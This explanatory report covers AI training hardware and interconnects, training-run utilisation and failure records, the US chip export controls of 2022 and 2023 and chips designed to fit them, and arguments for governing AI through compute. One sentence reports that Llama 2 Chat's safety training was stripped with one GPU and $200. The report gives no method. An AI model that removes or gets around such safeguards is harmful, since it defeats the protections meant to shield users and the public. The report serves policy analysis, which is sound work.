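| Form of parallelism | Data sent per GPU per step | Time over NVLink | Time over the network |
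|---|---|---|---|
| Tensor | 240 GB | 0.5 seconds | 4.8 seconds |
| Pipeline | 1 GB | 0.002 seconds | 0.02 seconds |
| Data | 13 GB | 0.03 seconds | 0.25 seconds |

Gradients can cross the slower network between servers with little delay, partly because a chip can send many of them while it is still computing others. Tensor parallelism across servers would have added more than four seconds to a six-second step, because the GPUs must wait for most of its traffic. Link speed therefore limits training, which is why the first US export controls, in October 2022, covered it. Nvidia's A800 for the Chinese market was an A100 with slower links.

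The effect of slower links on training time is less clear. Jouppi and colleagues simulated a TPU v4 system with fast links only within groups of eight chips and InfiniBand between the groups. Adding up gradients took 1.8 to 2.4 times as long. Because communication is only part of a training step, they thought a whole run might slow by as little as about 10%. Their simulator left out some of the work that InfiniBand would put on the host processors, so the true slowdown could be larger.

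Google Cloud also reports training a model with 70 billion parameters on four Trillium pods and then on 36, which contain 9,216 chips. The larger system kept 99% of the speed per chip, although each chip had only about 12.5 gigabytes per second for traffic outside its pod, compared with 400 inside it. Google chose the test and the software, and the model was small for that many chips. Still, the result suggests that good engineers can work around a slow network as long as chips have fast connections within some groups.

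### Optical switches in a TPU v4 pod

When Google planned the v4, it wanted a pod with four times as many chips as a v3 pod, and keeping that many chips usable was a more basic problem than speed. All chips in a training run update the model together, so the failure of one process stops the whole run. The cables between chips in a v3 pod were fixed, so a job for 256 chips needed 256 adjacent chips that were all working and idle.

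A v4 pod consists of 64 cubes. Each cube fills one rack and holds 64 chips in a four-by-four-by-four arrangement, with copper cables joining the chips. Each of the cube's six faces has 16 outward links, for a total of 96 per cube. These links are optical fibres that run to 48 switches, which all the cubes share. Inside a switch, tiny mirrors tilt to send light from one fibre into another.

Fibres from opposite faces of a cube go to the same switch. If the mirrors connect a cube's right face to its own left face, the 64 chips form a closed loop in that direction. If they connect it to the left face of another cube, the two cubes become part of a larger block, wherever the second one stands in the building. The switches only reflect light, so they need little power and work at any data rate the fibre can carry. Google sets the mirrors once for each job. The fibres and switches account for less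 than 5% of the system's cost and less than 3% of its power.

The mirrors let a pod keep working when some of its host computers fail. A pod has 1,024 hosts, one for every four chips. If each is available 99% of the time and failures are independent, all 1,024 will almost never work at once. Even at 99.9% they will do so only 36% of the time. But a cube has only 16 hosts, which at 99% are all working about 85% of the time. On average 54 of the 64 cubes are therefore intact, and the mirrors can join almost any selection of them into one machine. In practice Google could run jobs of about 3,000 chips with hosts that were available 99% of the time, while a pod with fixed cables would have needed 99.9%.

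*Resiliency at Scale* (Zu, Ghaffarkhah and colleagues, 2024) describes how the software uses this. A program on every host monitors the hardware. When it finds a fault, the scheduler warns the job, which saves a copy of the model if possible. The scheduler then picks a healthy cube, the mirrors turn and training resumes from the latest copy. The paper reports 99.98% availability for the system and hardware outages in about 1% of training jobs. That 1% covers jobs of every size, and on a sample day in November 2022, 29% of the slices that v4 users requested had fewer than 64 chips. A frontier run on thousands of chips would have outages far more often.

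The switches also let developers match the shape of the machine to the way they split the model. Pipeline parallelism might suit a long block of 4 by 4 by 32 chips, while other jobs run better on a cube of 8 by 8 by 8. Jouppi and colleagues used an automatic search to choose both the shape and the split for 512 chips. With the settings it found, one language model ran 2.3 times as fast as with a novice's settings, and GPT-3 ran 1.2 times as fast as with an expert's.

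### The training runs on record

Utilisation below is the developer's own figure or a calculation from published numbers, except for GPT-4, where every figure is an outside estimate.

| Model | Published | Chips | Duration | Utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | 2020 | 10,000 V100 | 15 days | 20% |
| PaLM (Google) | 2022 | 6,144 TPU v4 | 50 days, plus 14 days on half the chips | 46% |
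| LLaMA 65B (Meta) | 2023 | 2,048 A100 | 21 days | 49% |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI), outside estimate | 2023 | 25,000 A100 | 90 to 100 days | 32% to 36% |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra (Google) | 2023 | TPU v4, number unpublished | unpublished | unpublished |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (Google) | 2024 | several TPU v4 pods of 4,096 | unpublished | unpublished |
| Llama 3 405B (Meta) | 2024 | up to 16,384 H100 | 30.8 million GPU-hours | 38% to 43% |
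| Apple's server model | 2024 | 8,192 TPU v4 | unpublished | 52% |

GPT-3 came just before the A100. OpenAI reported that training took 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP on V100s in a Microsoft cluster, but not how many V100s it used or for how long. Patterson and colleagues at Google published both figures in a 2021 study of the carbon emissions of training. They reported that each V100 averaged 24.6 trillion FLOP/s, a fifth of its peak.

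Developers soon learned to use their chips more efficiently. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) reproduces a formula from Nvidia's engineers that estimates training time as 8TP/nX, where T is the number of tokens, P the number of parameters, n the number of chips and X the operations per second that each chip achieves. The factor is eight instead of the usual six because the software discards intermediate results to save memory and later repeats the forward pass to recover them, which adds two operations per parameter and token. For GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, the formula gives 34 days on 1,024 A100s running at 140 trillion FLOP/s each. That is about a quarter of the chip-days of the original run. The A100's peak speed is only 2.5 times that of the chip used in that run, so the rest of the reduction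 came from better utilisation. The same paper calculates 49% utilisation for LLaMA 65B, based on Meta's report that each A100 processed about 380 tokens per second.

Google's PaLM had 540 billion parameters and took about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP to train, eight times as much as GPT-3. It trained on two TPU v4 pods, using 3,072 chips in each. Each pod held a full copy of the model, and only gradients crossed the data-centre network between them. Google did not use pipeline parallelism, because fast links connected all the chips in a pod. It reported utilisation of 46.2% counting only the necessary arithmetic, and 57.8% counting the repeated forward passes as well. Jouppi and colleagues' statement that language models train at about 60% of peak on the v4 probably also counts the repeated passes.

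PaLM's 46% utilisation applies only to the periods when training was going well. Dividing its total compute by the peak capacity of all its chip-hours gives about 30%, so a training time estimated from a developer's headline utilisation will be too short. The chip-hours include downtime and repeated steps, and early in the run Google used smaller batches of text, which keep the chips less busy. About 20 times during the run, the model's error suddenly jumped, and the engineers went back to an earlier copy and skipped the next few hundred batches.

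Training Llama 3 405B took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, about 120 times as much as GPT-3. Meta's cluster could have repeated GPT-3's training in 13 hours. Meta had some 24,000 GPUs on that network but used at most 16,384 for the run. Utilisation fell from 43% on 8,192 GPUs to 41% on 16,384 because Meta doubled the number of copies of the model but kept the amount of text per step constant, which left each copy with half as many sequences to fill its pipeline. In a later stage, which trained on sequences of 131,072 tokens, utilisation was 38%.

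Meta also published the most detailed failure record of any frontier run. The run stopped 466 times in 54 days, and 419 of the stops were unplanned, about one every three hours. Meta traced about 78% of the unplanned stops to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. Faulty GPUs caused 148, faults in the GPUs' high-bandwidth memory 72, software bugs 54, and network switches and cables 35. Three stops needed much manual work, and software restarted the run after the others. Meta says that more than 90% of the time still went into useful training, which means each stop cost at most about 17 minutes on average.

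An individual H100 was reasonably reliable. If all 16,384 were running throughout, there was one unplanned stop for every six years of GPU time. But one fault stops them all, so at the same rate a cluster of 100,000 would stop every half hour.

Google said it trained Gemini 1.0 on TPU v4 and v5e chips, with the largest version, Ultra, trained on a large fleet of v4s in more than one data centre. It kept spare cubes ready in each pod and stored copies of the model's state in the memory of other chips, so that a restart did not depend on slow disks. Google reported that the share of time spent on useful new steps rose from 85% to 97% for its largest job. It also expected chips to produce wrong numbers without an error message every week or two, which can spoil a model if nobody notices. Google trained Gemini 1.5 Pro on several full v4 pods in several data centres.

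Apple, which designs its own processors for phones and computers, trained its foundation models on Google's TPUs. The server model used eight groups of 1,024 v4 chips, with only data-parallel traffic between the groups. A smaller model for phones started its training on 2,048 v5p chips. Apple reported 52% utilisation, the highest in the table, but its paper did not give the server model's size, so outsiders cannot check the figure or calculate the training compute.

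### How far to trust these figures

Nearly all of this evidence comes from the developers, and no outside auditor verified it. Where a developer published enough, though, readers can compare its numbers with one another. Meta reported 30.8 million GPU-hours for Llama 3 405B. At 400 trillion FLOP/s per GPU, that would yield 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP. The model needed 3.8 × 10^25, which is 14% less, and that difference is about what one would expect from the stops and the slower long-text stage.

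Such checks became rarer as competition grew. Google published PaLM's chip count, training hours and utilisation in 2022, but a year later it withheld Gemini's size, chip count and training time. Anthropic's 2024 document on Claude 3 named Amazon and Google as cloud providers but did not name a chip. Meta, by contrast, published more with each Llama model. The record therefore overrepresents companies that had reasons to publish, and it has the least detail on some of the most capable models of the period.

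The most important gap in the public record is GPT-4. OpenAI withheld the model's size, hardware and training compute from its March 2023 technical report, citing competition and safety. The usual figures come from SemiAnalysis, which in July 2023 described a run on about 25,000 A100s for 90 to 100 days. At the utilisation it reported, that run would have used 1.9 to 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP. SemiAnalysis also reported 280 billion active parameters and 13 trillion tokens, which give 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP by the formula 6PD. The two estimates are consistent, but both rest on figures from the same unnamed sources. In March 2024 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that a GPT model with 1.8 trillion parameters had taken three to five months to train on 25,000 A100s. That matches the total size and chip count in SemiAnalysis's account, though Huang did not name GPT-4 and may have been repeating figures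 already in circulation.

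## October 2022 to 2023: the first US export controls and the chips designed to fit them

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, issued the first US controls on AI accelerators on 7 October 2022. Its rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), required a licence to send the most powerful chips, or computers containing them, to China. BIS would review applications for these chips with a presumption of denial, which was in practice close to a ban. It did not soften that policy until January 2026, when its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced case-by-case review for certain chips.

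BIS gave military and human-rights reasons for the controls. It wrote that China was using advanced computing to speed up military planning and logistics, run autonomous systems for radar and jamming, and design and test nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles. It also cited AI surveillance of Chinese citizens. BIS argued that China's policy of "military-civil fusion", which removes barriers between civilian companies and the arms industry, made it hard to tell what a purchase was for. It therefore applied the licence requirement to every buyer in China, including companies that wanted chips for online shopping or translation.

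It also applied to chips that never enter the United States, which matters because TSMC makes Nvidia's chips in Taiwan. Under a foreign direct product rule, US export law can cover foreign goods made with certain American technology, software or equipment, which practically every advanced chip factory uses. A Taiwanese factory therefore needed a licence to make a controlled chip for a Chinese designer. The same rule restricted sales of chip-making machines to China, a measure that relied on the small number of companies that make them.

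### The link-speed test and the A800

A chip needed a licence only if it was both fast at arithmetic and fast at exchanging data with other chips. For arithmetic, the exporter multiplied the chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length in bits of the numbers it was processing. The limit was 4,800, which a chip reaches with 300 trillion operations per second at 16 bits or 600 trillion at 8 bits. For data exchange, the limit was 600 gigabytes per second, added up over both directions of all the chip's connections except those to its memory.

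The A100 has a 16-bit peak of 312 trillion operations per second, so it scored 4,992. Its NVLink connections carry 600 gigabytes per second. BIS did not explain how it chose the limits, but it seems to have set both just low enough to cover the A100.

Nvidia announced the A800 for Chinese customers in November 2022. It had the A100's arithmetic speed and memory, but Nvidia had cut its NVLink speed to 400 gigabytes per second. The standard expansion slot added about 64, bringing the total to 464. The H800, a version of the H100, followed in 2023. Its NVLink speed was also 400, compared with the H100's 900, and a faster slot brought its total to about 528. Its arithmetic score was more than three times the limit, but Nvidia could sell it to China without a licence because its data exchange speed was below the limit of 600.

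The training run for Llama 3 405B shows roughly how much the H800's slower links would slow training. NVLink traffic took an estimated half second of each six-second training step. An H800 can send only 200 gigabytes per second in each direction, so the same traffic would take 1.2 seconds. Even if none of it overlapped with arithmetic, each step would take only about 11% longer. A Chinese developer could make up for that by using roughly 11% more chips, or by splitting its model in a way that needed less traffic. The Chinese company DeepSeek later trained its V3 model on H800s.

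### Total processing performance

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) came to a similar conclusion within a year. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), issued in October and effective from 17 November, said that chips outside the original limits could offer "nearly comparable AI model training capability". BIS therefore dropped the link-speed test. One of its replies to public comments in the same document claims that it had kept the test, but the new definition does not include it, and the law firms Squire Patton Boggs (2023) and Baker McKenzie both told clients that the test had been removed.

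The arithmetic test stayed under a new name, total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's peak number of multiply-and-add steps per second, in trillions. The formula doubles it because each step is one multiplication and one addition. Manufacturers normally count both in their advertised speeds, so an exporter can usually multiply the advertised speed by the bit length. The exporter has to use the dense speed rather than the "sparse" speed, which is twice as high.

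Companies had complained that the 2022 definition was unclear. It used the length of the longest input or output of an operation, so a chip that multiplies 16-bit numbers but keeps its running totals in 32 bits could arguably be counted as 16-bit or 32-bit. The new definition uses only the length of the numbers being multiplied.

Multiplying by the bit length largely cancels the extra speed a chip gains from shorter numbers. The A100 scores 4,992 at both 16 bits (312 × 16) and 8 bits (624 × 8). If a chip's scores differ between precisions, the exporter must use the highest.

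### Performance density

A limit on TPP alone would have left an obvious way around the rule. A manufacturer could have cut the H100's design, which has a TPP of about 15,800, into four small chips of about 3,960 each, all below 4,800. BIS wanted to stop customers from buying many small chips that together did the work of one restricted chip, so it added a second measure:

performance density = TPP ÷ chip area in square millimetres

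A quarter of an H100 has a quarter of the TPP on a quarter of the area, so its density is the same as the whole chip's. The area counts only silicon with non-planar transistors, the kind in modern chips, so a designer cannot lower the density by adding cheap, older silicon to the package.

For data-centre chips going to China, the two measures combine as follows:

| TPP | Performance density | Requirement |
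|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | any | licence, with a presumption of denial |
| 1,600 to 4,800 | 5.92 or more | licence, with a presumption of denial |
| 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 | notice to BIS, which has 25 days to object |
| 1,600 to 2,400 | 3.2 to 5.92 | notice to BIS, which has 25 days to object |
| anything else | anything else | none under this rule |

Someone who wanted to escape the rule would now have to divide an H100 into ten pieces, each with a TPP of about 1,583, and connect them all.

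Chips not designed or marketed for data centres are exempt if their TPP is below 4,800. Exporters must notify BIS before shipping such chips to China if their TPP is above that. Nvidia's RTX 4090, its top gaming card in 2023, had a TPP of about 5,285, and Nvidia soon released a slightly slower version for China.

BIS also extended the licence requirement to several dozen more countries, including Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam, because it worried that chips would reach China through them. Applications for those countries had a presumption of approval unless the buyer or its ultimate parent was headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo.

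BIS gave factories a warning sign to help them recognise, without any calculation, orders they should question: a chip with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory, ordered by a customer that was in a covered country or had a parent company in China. The A100 has about 54 billion transistors and the H100 about 80 billion.

### The formula applied to GPUs and TPUs

The table uses Nvidia's and Google's published speeds. The H20 was Nvidia's next chip for China, and its area is based on analysts' reports that it uses the same piece of silicon as the H100. Link speeds are in gigabytes per second and exclude the expansion slot.

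| Chip | 16-bit peak (trillions per second) | TPP | Area (mm²) | Density | Link speed | 2022 rule | 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 125 | 2,000 | 815 | 2.5 | 300 | free | free |
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 826 | 6.0 | 600 | licence | licence |
| A800 | 312 | 4,992 | 826 | 6.0 | 400 | free | licence |
| H100 | 989 | 15,832 | 814 | 19.4 | 900 | licence | licence |
| H800 | 989 | 15,832 | 814 | 19.4 | 400 | free | licence |
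| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 814 | 2.9 | 900 | free | free |
| TPU v4 | 275 | 4,400 | under 600 | over 7.3 | 600 | free | licence |
| TPU v5p | 459 | 7,344 | unpublished | unknown | 1,200 | licence | licence |

The H100's total processing performance (TPP) is 15,832, which is its 8-bit speed of 1,979 teraflops multiplied by 8. The National Law Review (2026) gives the same figure for the H100 and 20,919 for AMD's MI325X.

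Both versions of the rule name tensor processing units in their lists of covered chips, so they apply to more than GPUs. The TPU v4's 16-bit speed gives it a TPP of 275 × 16 = 4,400, and its 8-bit speed gives only half that. The higher figure is 8% below the 2022 limit, so the original rule did not cover the chip, even though Google had trained PaLM on it. The 2023 rule does cover it, because of its density. Google has disclosed only that the chip's area is less than 600 square millimetres, which puts its density above 7.3, well over the 5.92 threshold.

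The v5p's TPP is high enough to require a licence whatever its area. The cheaper v5e has a TPP of 197 × 16 = 3,152. Google has not published its area, but it would have to exceed 1,970 square millimetres for the density to fall below 1.6. No factory can print a single chip that large, so an exporter would need to at least notify BIS. Trillium performs 918 trillion operations per second, so its TPP is 14,688, close to the H100's.

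Neither rule restricted the V100, which OpenAI had used to train GPT-3. BIS was trying to keep the newest chips from Chinese developers, and they could still get everything they needed to repeat the frontier work of 2020, though the work would be slow and they would spend a lot on electricity.

### The H20

Nvidia designed the H20 to fit the 2023 limits. Its TPP of 2,368 is 1.3% below 2,400, and its density of 2.9 is below 3.2. It would be hard to make a single piece of silicon with a much higher TPP without having to notify BIS. A TPP of almost 2,400 at a density just under 3.2 takes about 750 square millimetres. Above 2,400, avoiding notification would require a density below 1.6, and so at least 1,500 square millimetres, but chip-making machines cannot print much more than 850. Nvidia therefore used a chip as large as the H100 and turned off most of its capacity for matrix arithmetic.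 Two smaller chips for China, the L20 and L2, were similarly close to other limits in the table, the L20 on density and the L2 on TPP.

TPP and density don't measure memory or the links between chips, and Nvidia made the H20 strong in both. It has 96 gigabytes of memory that delivers 4 trillion bytes per second, both about a fifth more than the H100. Its NVLink speed is 900 gigabytes per second, the full speed that the 2022 rule had kept out of China.

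For training, these strengths do not make up for the slow arithmetic. The run of 10^25 FLOP that takes 10,000 H100s 29 days at 40% utilisation would take 10,000 H20s more than six months at the same utilisation. An H20 might achieve higher utilisation, because its arithmetic units are idle less often for lack of data, but even at an impossible 100% the run would take about 78 days.

The H20 is roughly a fifth faster than the H100 at generating text for a single user. A model with 70 billion parameters at 8 bits each occupies 70 gigabytes, which fits on either chip. To write one token, the chip has to read all 70 gigabytes from memory, which takes an H100 about 21 milliseconds and an H20 about 17.5. With several users at once, the chip reads the parameters once for all of them but repeats the arithmetic for each, and the H20 is slower at arithmetic. On peak figures, and leaving out the memory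 traffic for each user's own text, the H100 overtakes it at about 45 simultaneous users. The H20 is also much slower at processing a long prompt, because the chip handles all the prompt's tokens together, as it does in training.

It is debatable whether this is a mistake in the formula. BIS described the 2023 limits mainly as a way to control chips for training large models, and by that standard the H20 is a severe downgrade. But BIS also justified the controls by citing the Chinese military's use of such models, and its formula did little to limit chips for running them. One practical advantage of TPP is that an exporter can calculate it from a data sheet. A measure that included memory would have needed an agreed weight for it, and the right weight depends on the model and the number of users.

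In December 2023 Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, warned that if a company redesigned a chip to get around the export limits and the chip enabled China to do AI, she would control it the very next day. The US government did not require a licence to export the H20 to China until April 2025.

BIS was still considering limits on the links between chips. In the 2023 document, it asked for ideas on how to exempt products that could not join a large cluster. Its example was a group of up to 256 accelerators with fast connections to each other but a limit of 1 gigabyte per second to the outside, in at least one direction. Each of Meta's H100s had an outside connection of 50 gigabytes per second. On its own, a group of 256 H100s at 40% utilisation would need about three years for a training run of 10^25 FLOP. Cryptographic keys inside the chips would identify which ones belonged to the same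 group. Limiting a group's outside connections would avoid the weakness of the 2022 test, which limited links inside a server only slightly and did not restrict the size of the whole cluster.

### Objections to the rules

BIS received 43 relevant comments on the 2022 rule. One commenter doubted that the controls would affect the Chinese military much, since its systems mostly use older chips made in China. The commenter expected China to develop better chips if it needed them, though more slowly and at considerable cost. BIS conceded that some Chinese weapons may not rely on the most advanced chips, but replied that hypersonic missiles and the supercomputers used in weapons design do. This answers only part of the objection, because a weapons laboratory needs far fewer chips than a company training frontier models. The controls may therefore have little effect on the laboratory even if they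 greatly slow the company.

Others thought the rule would help China's chip industry. Chinese suppliers would gain customers that American companies had to turn away, and foreign manufacturers might remove American parts and software from their products to escape US jurisdiction. American firms would also have less revenue from China to spend on research. BIS accepted that Chinese firms might fill some of the gap, but said it had aimed the rule at "key gateway items" that China could not yet make and would adjust the controls as that changed. This argument depends on how quickly Chinese manufacturers catch up, which nobody could measure in 2023.

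Critics also complained that only a small group of specialists could understand the 2022 rule, and that smaller companies would either break it unknowingly or refuse legal sales. BIS disagreed, but it rewrote the performance test with a technical advisory committee. The new version is clearer about how to calculate a chip's score, but it is probably not simpler overall, given the second measure, the two levels of restriction and the longer list of countries.

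BIS refused requests for more warning before new rules, arguing that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers stock up. They still had about a year to stock up on the A800 and H800, which Nvidia could sell freely until BIS extended the controls to cover them.

### Why Nvidia lost sales and Google did not

In late August 2022, before BIS published the rules, the US government sent notices to Nvidia and AMD limiting their exports (Wilson Sonsini, *BIS Implements New Semiconductor- and Supercomputer-related Export Controls and End-Use Controls*, 2022). Nvidia told investors that about $400 million of potential sales to China that quarter were at risk. In October 2023 the government told Nvidia to apply the new limits to its data-centre chips immediately, some weeks before the official date. The next month, Nvidia said that China and the other affected countries had accounted for 20% to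 25% of its data-centre revenue.

Google had no comparable sales to lose, because in those years it only rented TPUs out, from its own data centres. Export controls apply when someone sends an item to another country or transfers it within one, so Google would have needed a licence to install a v5p pod even in its own building in Shanghai. But BIS had advised companies in 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not in itself an export of the computer. A Chinese developer could therefore rent TPUs in an American data centre without anyone exporting one.

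### Renting computing power under the 2023 rule

The same reasoning applied to Nvidia's chips in a cloud company's data centre. One commenter on the 2022 rule warned that Chinese users could send their work to computers abroad, possibly including some in the United States. BIS replied that it shared the concern and was still considering what to do about it.

The 2023 rule required a licence to send controlled chips almost anywhere in the world if the exporter knew they were for a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent was in China or another arms-embargoed country. For example, a Chinese cloud company could no longer buy H100s for a data centre in Singapore without a licence. BIS said it wanted to stop Chinese companies from setting up servers in other countries to continue training their models.

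The rule did not clearly cover a Malaysian or American company that bought the chips for itself and rented them to Chinese customers. BIS only asked for advice on what further regulation such rentals might need, whether cloud companies could comply with it, and how those companies would recognise a customer developing a large AI model.

When BIS issued a rule on remote access in November 2026, it claimed that the 2023 wording had already covered some of these rentals. It argued that chips a foreign data centre used mainly to serve a Chinese company had been "for" that company all along. The National Law Review points out that the 2023 rule did not expressly include computing power delivered as a service, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls BIS's claims about earlier rentals "contestable". The 2023 document seems to support the critics.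 When a commenter raised this gap, BIS did not reply that the rule already restricted some rentals by Chinese companies, though it would have had good reason to if it believed so. This is not conclusive, because BIS's questions also covered data centres inside the United States, where no export takes place.

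## 2018 to 2024: the case for governing AI through its chips, and the objections

Researchers began to treat computing hardware as a policy question more than four years before the first export controls. In March 2018 Tim Hwang argued in *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence* that hardware affects AI's influence on the economy and on wider social concerns. Official reports of the time, such as one from the White House in 2016, mentioned computing power mainly as one of three factors behind recent breakthroughs.

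Two months later, OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) reported that the computation used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, growing more than 300,000-fold in all. Doubling every two years, the traditional pace of progress in chips, would have produced a sevenfold increase.

Growth that fast could not last, because five more years of it would have multiplied training compute by another 200,000. In later counts, training compute doubled roughly every six months, or grew about a thousandfold in five years. The price-performance of GPUs doubled only about every two years, so developers got most of the growth by paying for more chips. Frontier training therefore moved into large clusters that only a few companies could afford.

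Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) built a full case for compute governance on these facts in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. Compute governance means influencing AI development by monitoring, allocating or restricting the chips it needs. Five of the 19 authors worked at OpenAI, which such policies would affect, and others, including Haydn Belfield, worked at universities and research institutes. Sastry and colleagues say they disagree about which of the policies they describe would be desirable.

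### Why compute, and why it might be governable

Sastry and colleagues claim that frontier models need very large amounts of compute, and that governments can control compute more easily than the other things AI developers need.

The evidence that compute matters comes partly from scaling laws, equations that researchers fit to the results of many training runs. They predict a model's loss, which for a language model measures its average error in guessing the next token. In a well-known 2020 version from OpenAI researchers, loss is proportional to C^(−0.05), where C is training compute, so ten times the compute cuts the loss by about 11%. Later work changed the shape of these curves but still found large returns to scale.

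A lower loss usually means a more useful model, but the equation does not predict when a model will be able to design a virus or break into a bank's computers. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) describes a chain in which compute correlates with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk. None of these correlations is perfect, so compute predicts loss much better than it predicts risk.

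For the claim about control, Sastry and colleagues compare compute with the other inputs to AI, and with the finished model, on four properties:

| Property | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | high | low | low | medium | low |
| Excludability | high | medium | low | medium | medium |
| Quantifiability | high | medium | medium | low | low |
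| Supply chain concentration | high | low | medium | medium | high |

The grades are the authors' judgments, and compute's "high" for detectability needs qualifying. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling, so its owner needs a large building, permits and a substantial grid connection. But most large data centres hold ordinary servers, and a satellite image cannot show which chips are inside or what they are computing. A developer could also use a smaller cluster for longer. The run of 10^25 FLOP that takes 29 days on 10,000 H100s would take about six months on 1,600, whose servers would need only about 2 megawatts.

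Excludability means the holder of a good can keep others from using it. The owner of a chip can disconnect a user, and a chip running one job cannot run another at the same time. Published data and algorithms are much harder to withhold. Sastry and colleagues cite the US government's failed attempt to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s. But whoever has the chip holds the power to exclude, so a government gives up much of that power when it allows an export.

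Compute, unlike the skill of a research team, is also easy to quantify, because officials can count chips and read their speeds from data sheets. But a chip can be slow by one measure and fast by another, which limits this advantage. The H20, for example, had slow arithmetic but fast memory.

Sastry and colleagues argue that regulating the sale and use of AI, as governments do for most products, would come too late for the most severe risks. Anyone with a copy of a model can run it on fairly little hardware, which makes individual uses hard to find. Thieves may steal a model that its developer never released. A model could also cause harm far from where it runs, for example by designing a pathogen that other people then make. To act before such a model exists, a regulator has to monitor its development, and the easiest part to see is the use of large amounts of compute.

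### The supply chain, stage by stage

Sastry and colleagues put Nvidia's share of data-centre GPU design above 90%, based on figures from 2021 to 2023. The estimate excludes TPUs and other accelerators that cloud companies develop for themselves, so it overstates Nvidia's share of AI computing as a whole.

TSMC makes both Nvidia's and Google's chips. In 2020 it had about 90% of the market for contract manufacturing at process nodes of 10 nanometres and below, and Samsung had the rest. A process node is a generation of manufacturing technology. The figure in nanometres was once the size of the smallest features on a chip but is now only a label.

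ASML's extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines use light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres to project a circuit pattern onto coated silicon. Older machines use 193-nanometre light and need several exposures to print the finest patterns, which takes longer and spoils more chips. EUV took decades and billions of dollars to develop, so a rival is unlikely to appear soon.

Some chips that matter for frontier AI can be made without the EUV machines that only ASML sells. TSMC made the A100 on its original 7-nanometre process, which used only older machines. A country without EUV can therefore make chips of roughly that class if it accepts higher costs.

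SK Hynix supplied more than half of all high-bandwidth memory in 2025. This memory is made in stacks of several chips, with thousands of tiny vertical wires running through them. The last difficult step is advanced packaging, in which TSMC places the processor and the memory stacks side by side on a thin slab of silicon. The slab carries far more wires than a circuit board could, and the memory needs them to reach its full speed. In September 2023 TSMC's chairman, Mark Liu, said that a lack of packaging capacity was causing the shortage of AI chips.

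| Stage | Nvidia GPUs | Google TPUs | Concentration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia | Google and Broadcom | Nvidia had over 90% of data-centre GPUs (2021 to 2023) |
| EUV lithography machines | ASML | ASML | sole supplier |
| Fabrication | TSMC | TSMC | about 90% of contract work at 10 nm and below (2020) |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | SK Hynix had more than half (2025) |
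| Advanced packaging | TSMC | TSMC | TSMC has most of the capacity |

Nvidia and Google compete for customers but depend on the same suppliers, so a restriction on TSMC, ASML or the memory makers would affect both companies' chips. Micron is the only American company among the key manufacturers, so the US government needs either the cooperation of Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea or a legal tool such as the foreign direct product rule. Restricting supply may also weaken the power to do so over time. Sastry and colleagues warn that countries cut off from the supply chain will try to build a separate one.

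### What governments could do with it

Control over chips could give governments what Sastry and colleagues call visibility, allocation and enforcement. Visibility means knowing who is building what. Outside China, a few cloud companies own most of the data centres that can train large models, so a regulator could require those companies to identify their biggest customers and report very large jobs. These reports would show how many chip-hours a job used, but not what the model can do.

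Allocation means changing who has compute. Governments already do this when they subsidise computing for universities or restrict exports. A more ambitious proposal is a "CERN for AI", a joint international laboratory modelled on the particle-physics centre near Geneva. Members could share the costs and pause together if one of them had safety concerns. Sastry and colleagues warn that, in the worst case, an oppressive government could gain control of the laboratory.

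Enforcement can be as simple as a cloud company cutting off a customer who breaks the rules. The paper also considers technical measures inside chips, such as a limit on how many can work together, and a lock that would block a training run unless several parties approved it, like the devices that prevent one person from arming a nuclear weapon. It calls these technical measures "highly speculative".

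### The comparison with uranium

In an appendix, Sastry and colleagues compare AI chips with uranium. Enriching uranium and training frontier models both require large, expensive facilities, and the results can be useful or dangerous. International inspectors keep accounts of nuclear material from the mine to the reactor, and governments could keep similar accounts of chips from the factory to the data centre. This might be easier for chips in one respect, because some steps in their production have only one manufacturer, while each type of sensitive equipment that the Nuclear Suppliers Group oversees has between 6 and 59.

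The physical comparison between chips and uranium is loose. A chip is more like the centrifuge that enriches uranium than the uranium itself, because it does the processing. Chips are not radioactive, so a customs officer cannot find them with a radiation detector. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched form as enough for a possible bomb, and better software does not reduce that quantity, whereas the compute needed for a given AI capability falls every year.

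AI differs most from nuclear weapons after a model has been trained. People who knew how to design a bomb have often been unable to build one because they lacked the material, but someone who downloads a trained model's parameters has the finished product and can skip the training. In one experiment that Sastry and colleagues cite, researchers removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 Chat with one GPU and $200. Chip accounting could help a government find the developer of a new model, but it could do very little about copies once they were public.

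The authors acknowledge that the nuclear system took decades to develop, mostly in response to crises, and that North Korea got around it.

### Training compute in law

Several governments have used training compute to decide which developers have special duties. They chose compute because developers can estimate it before training, from the number of parameters and tokens, whereas nobody can test a model's dangers until the model exists.

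| Law | Threshold | Main duties | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | tell the government about training, security and safety tests | October 2023 to January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents | duties began in August 2025 |
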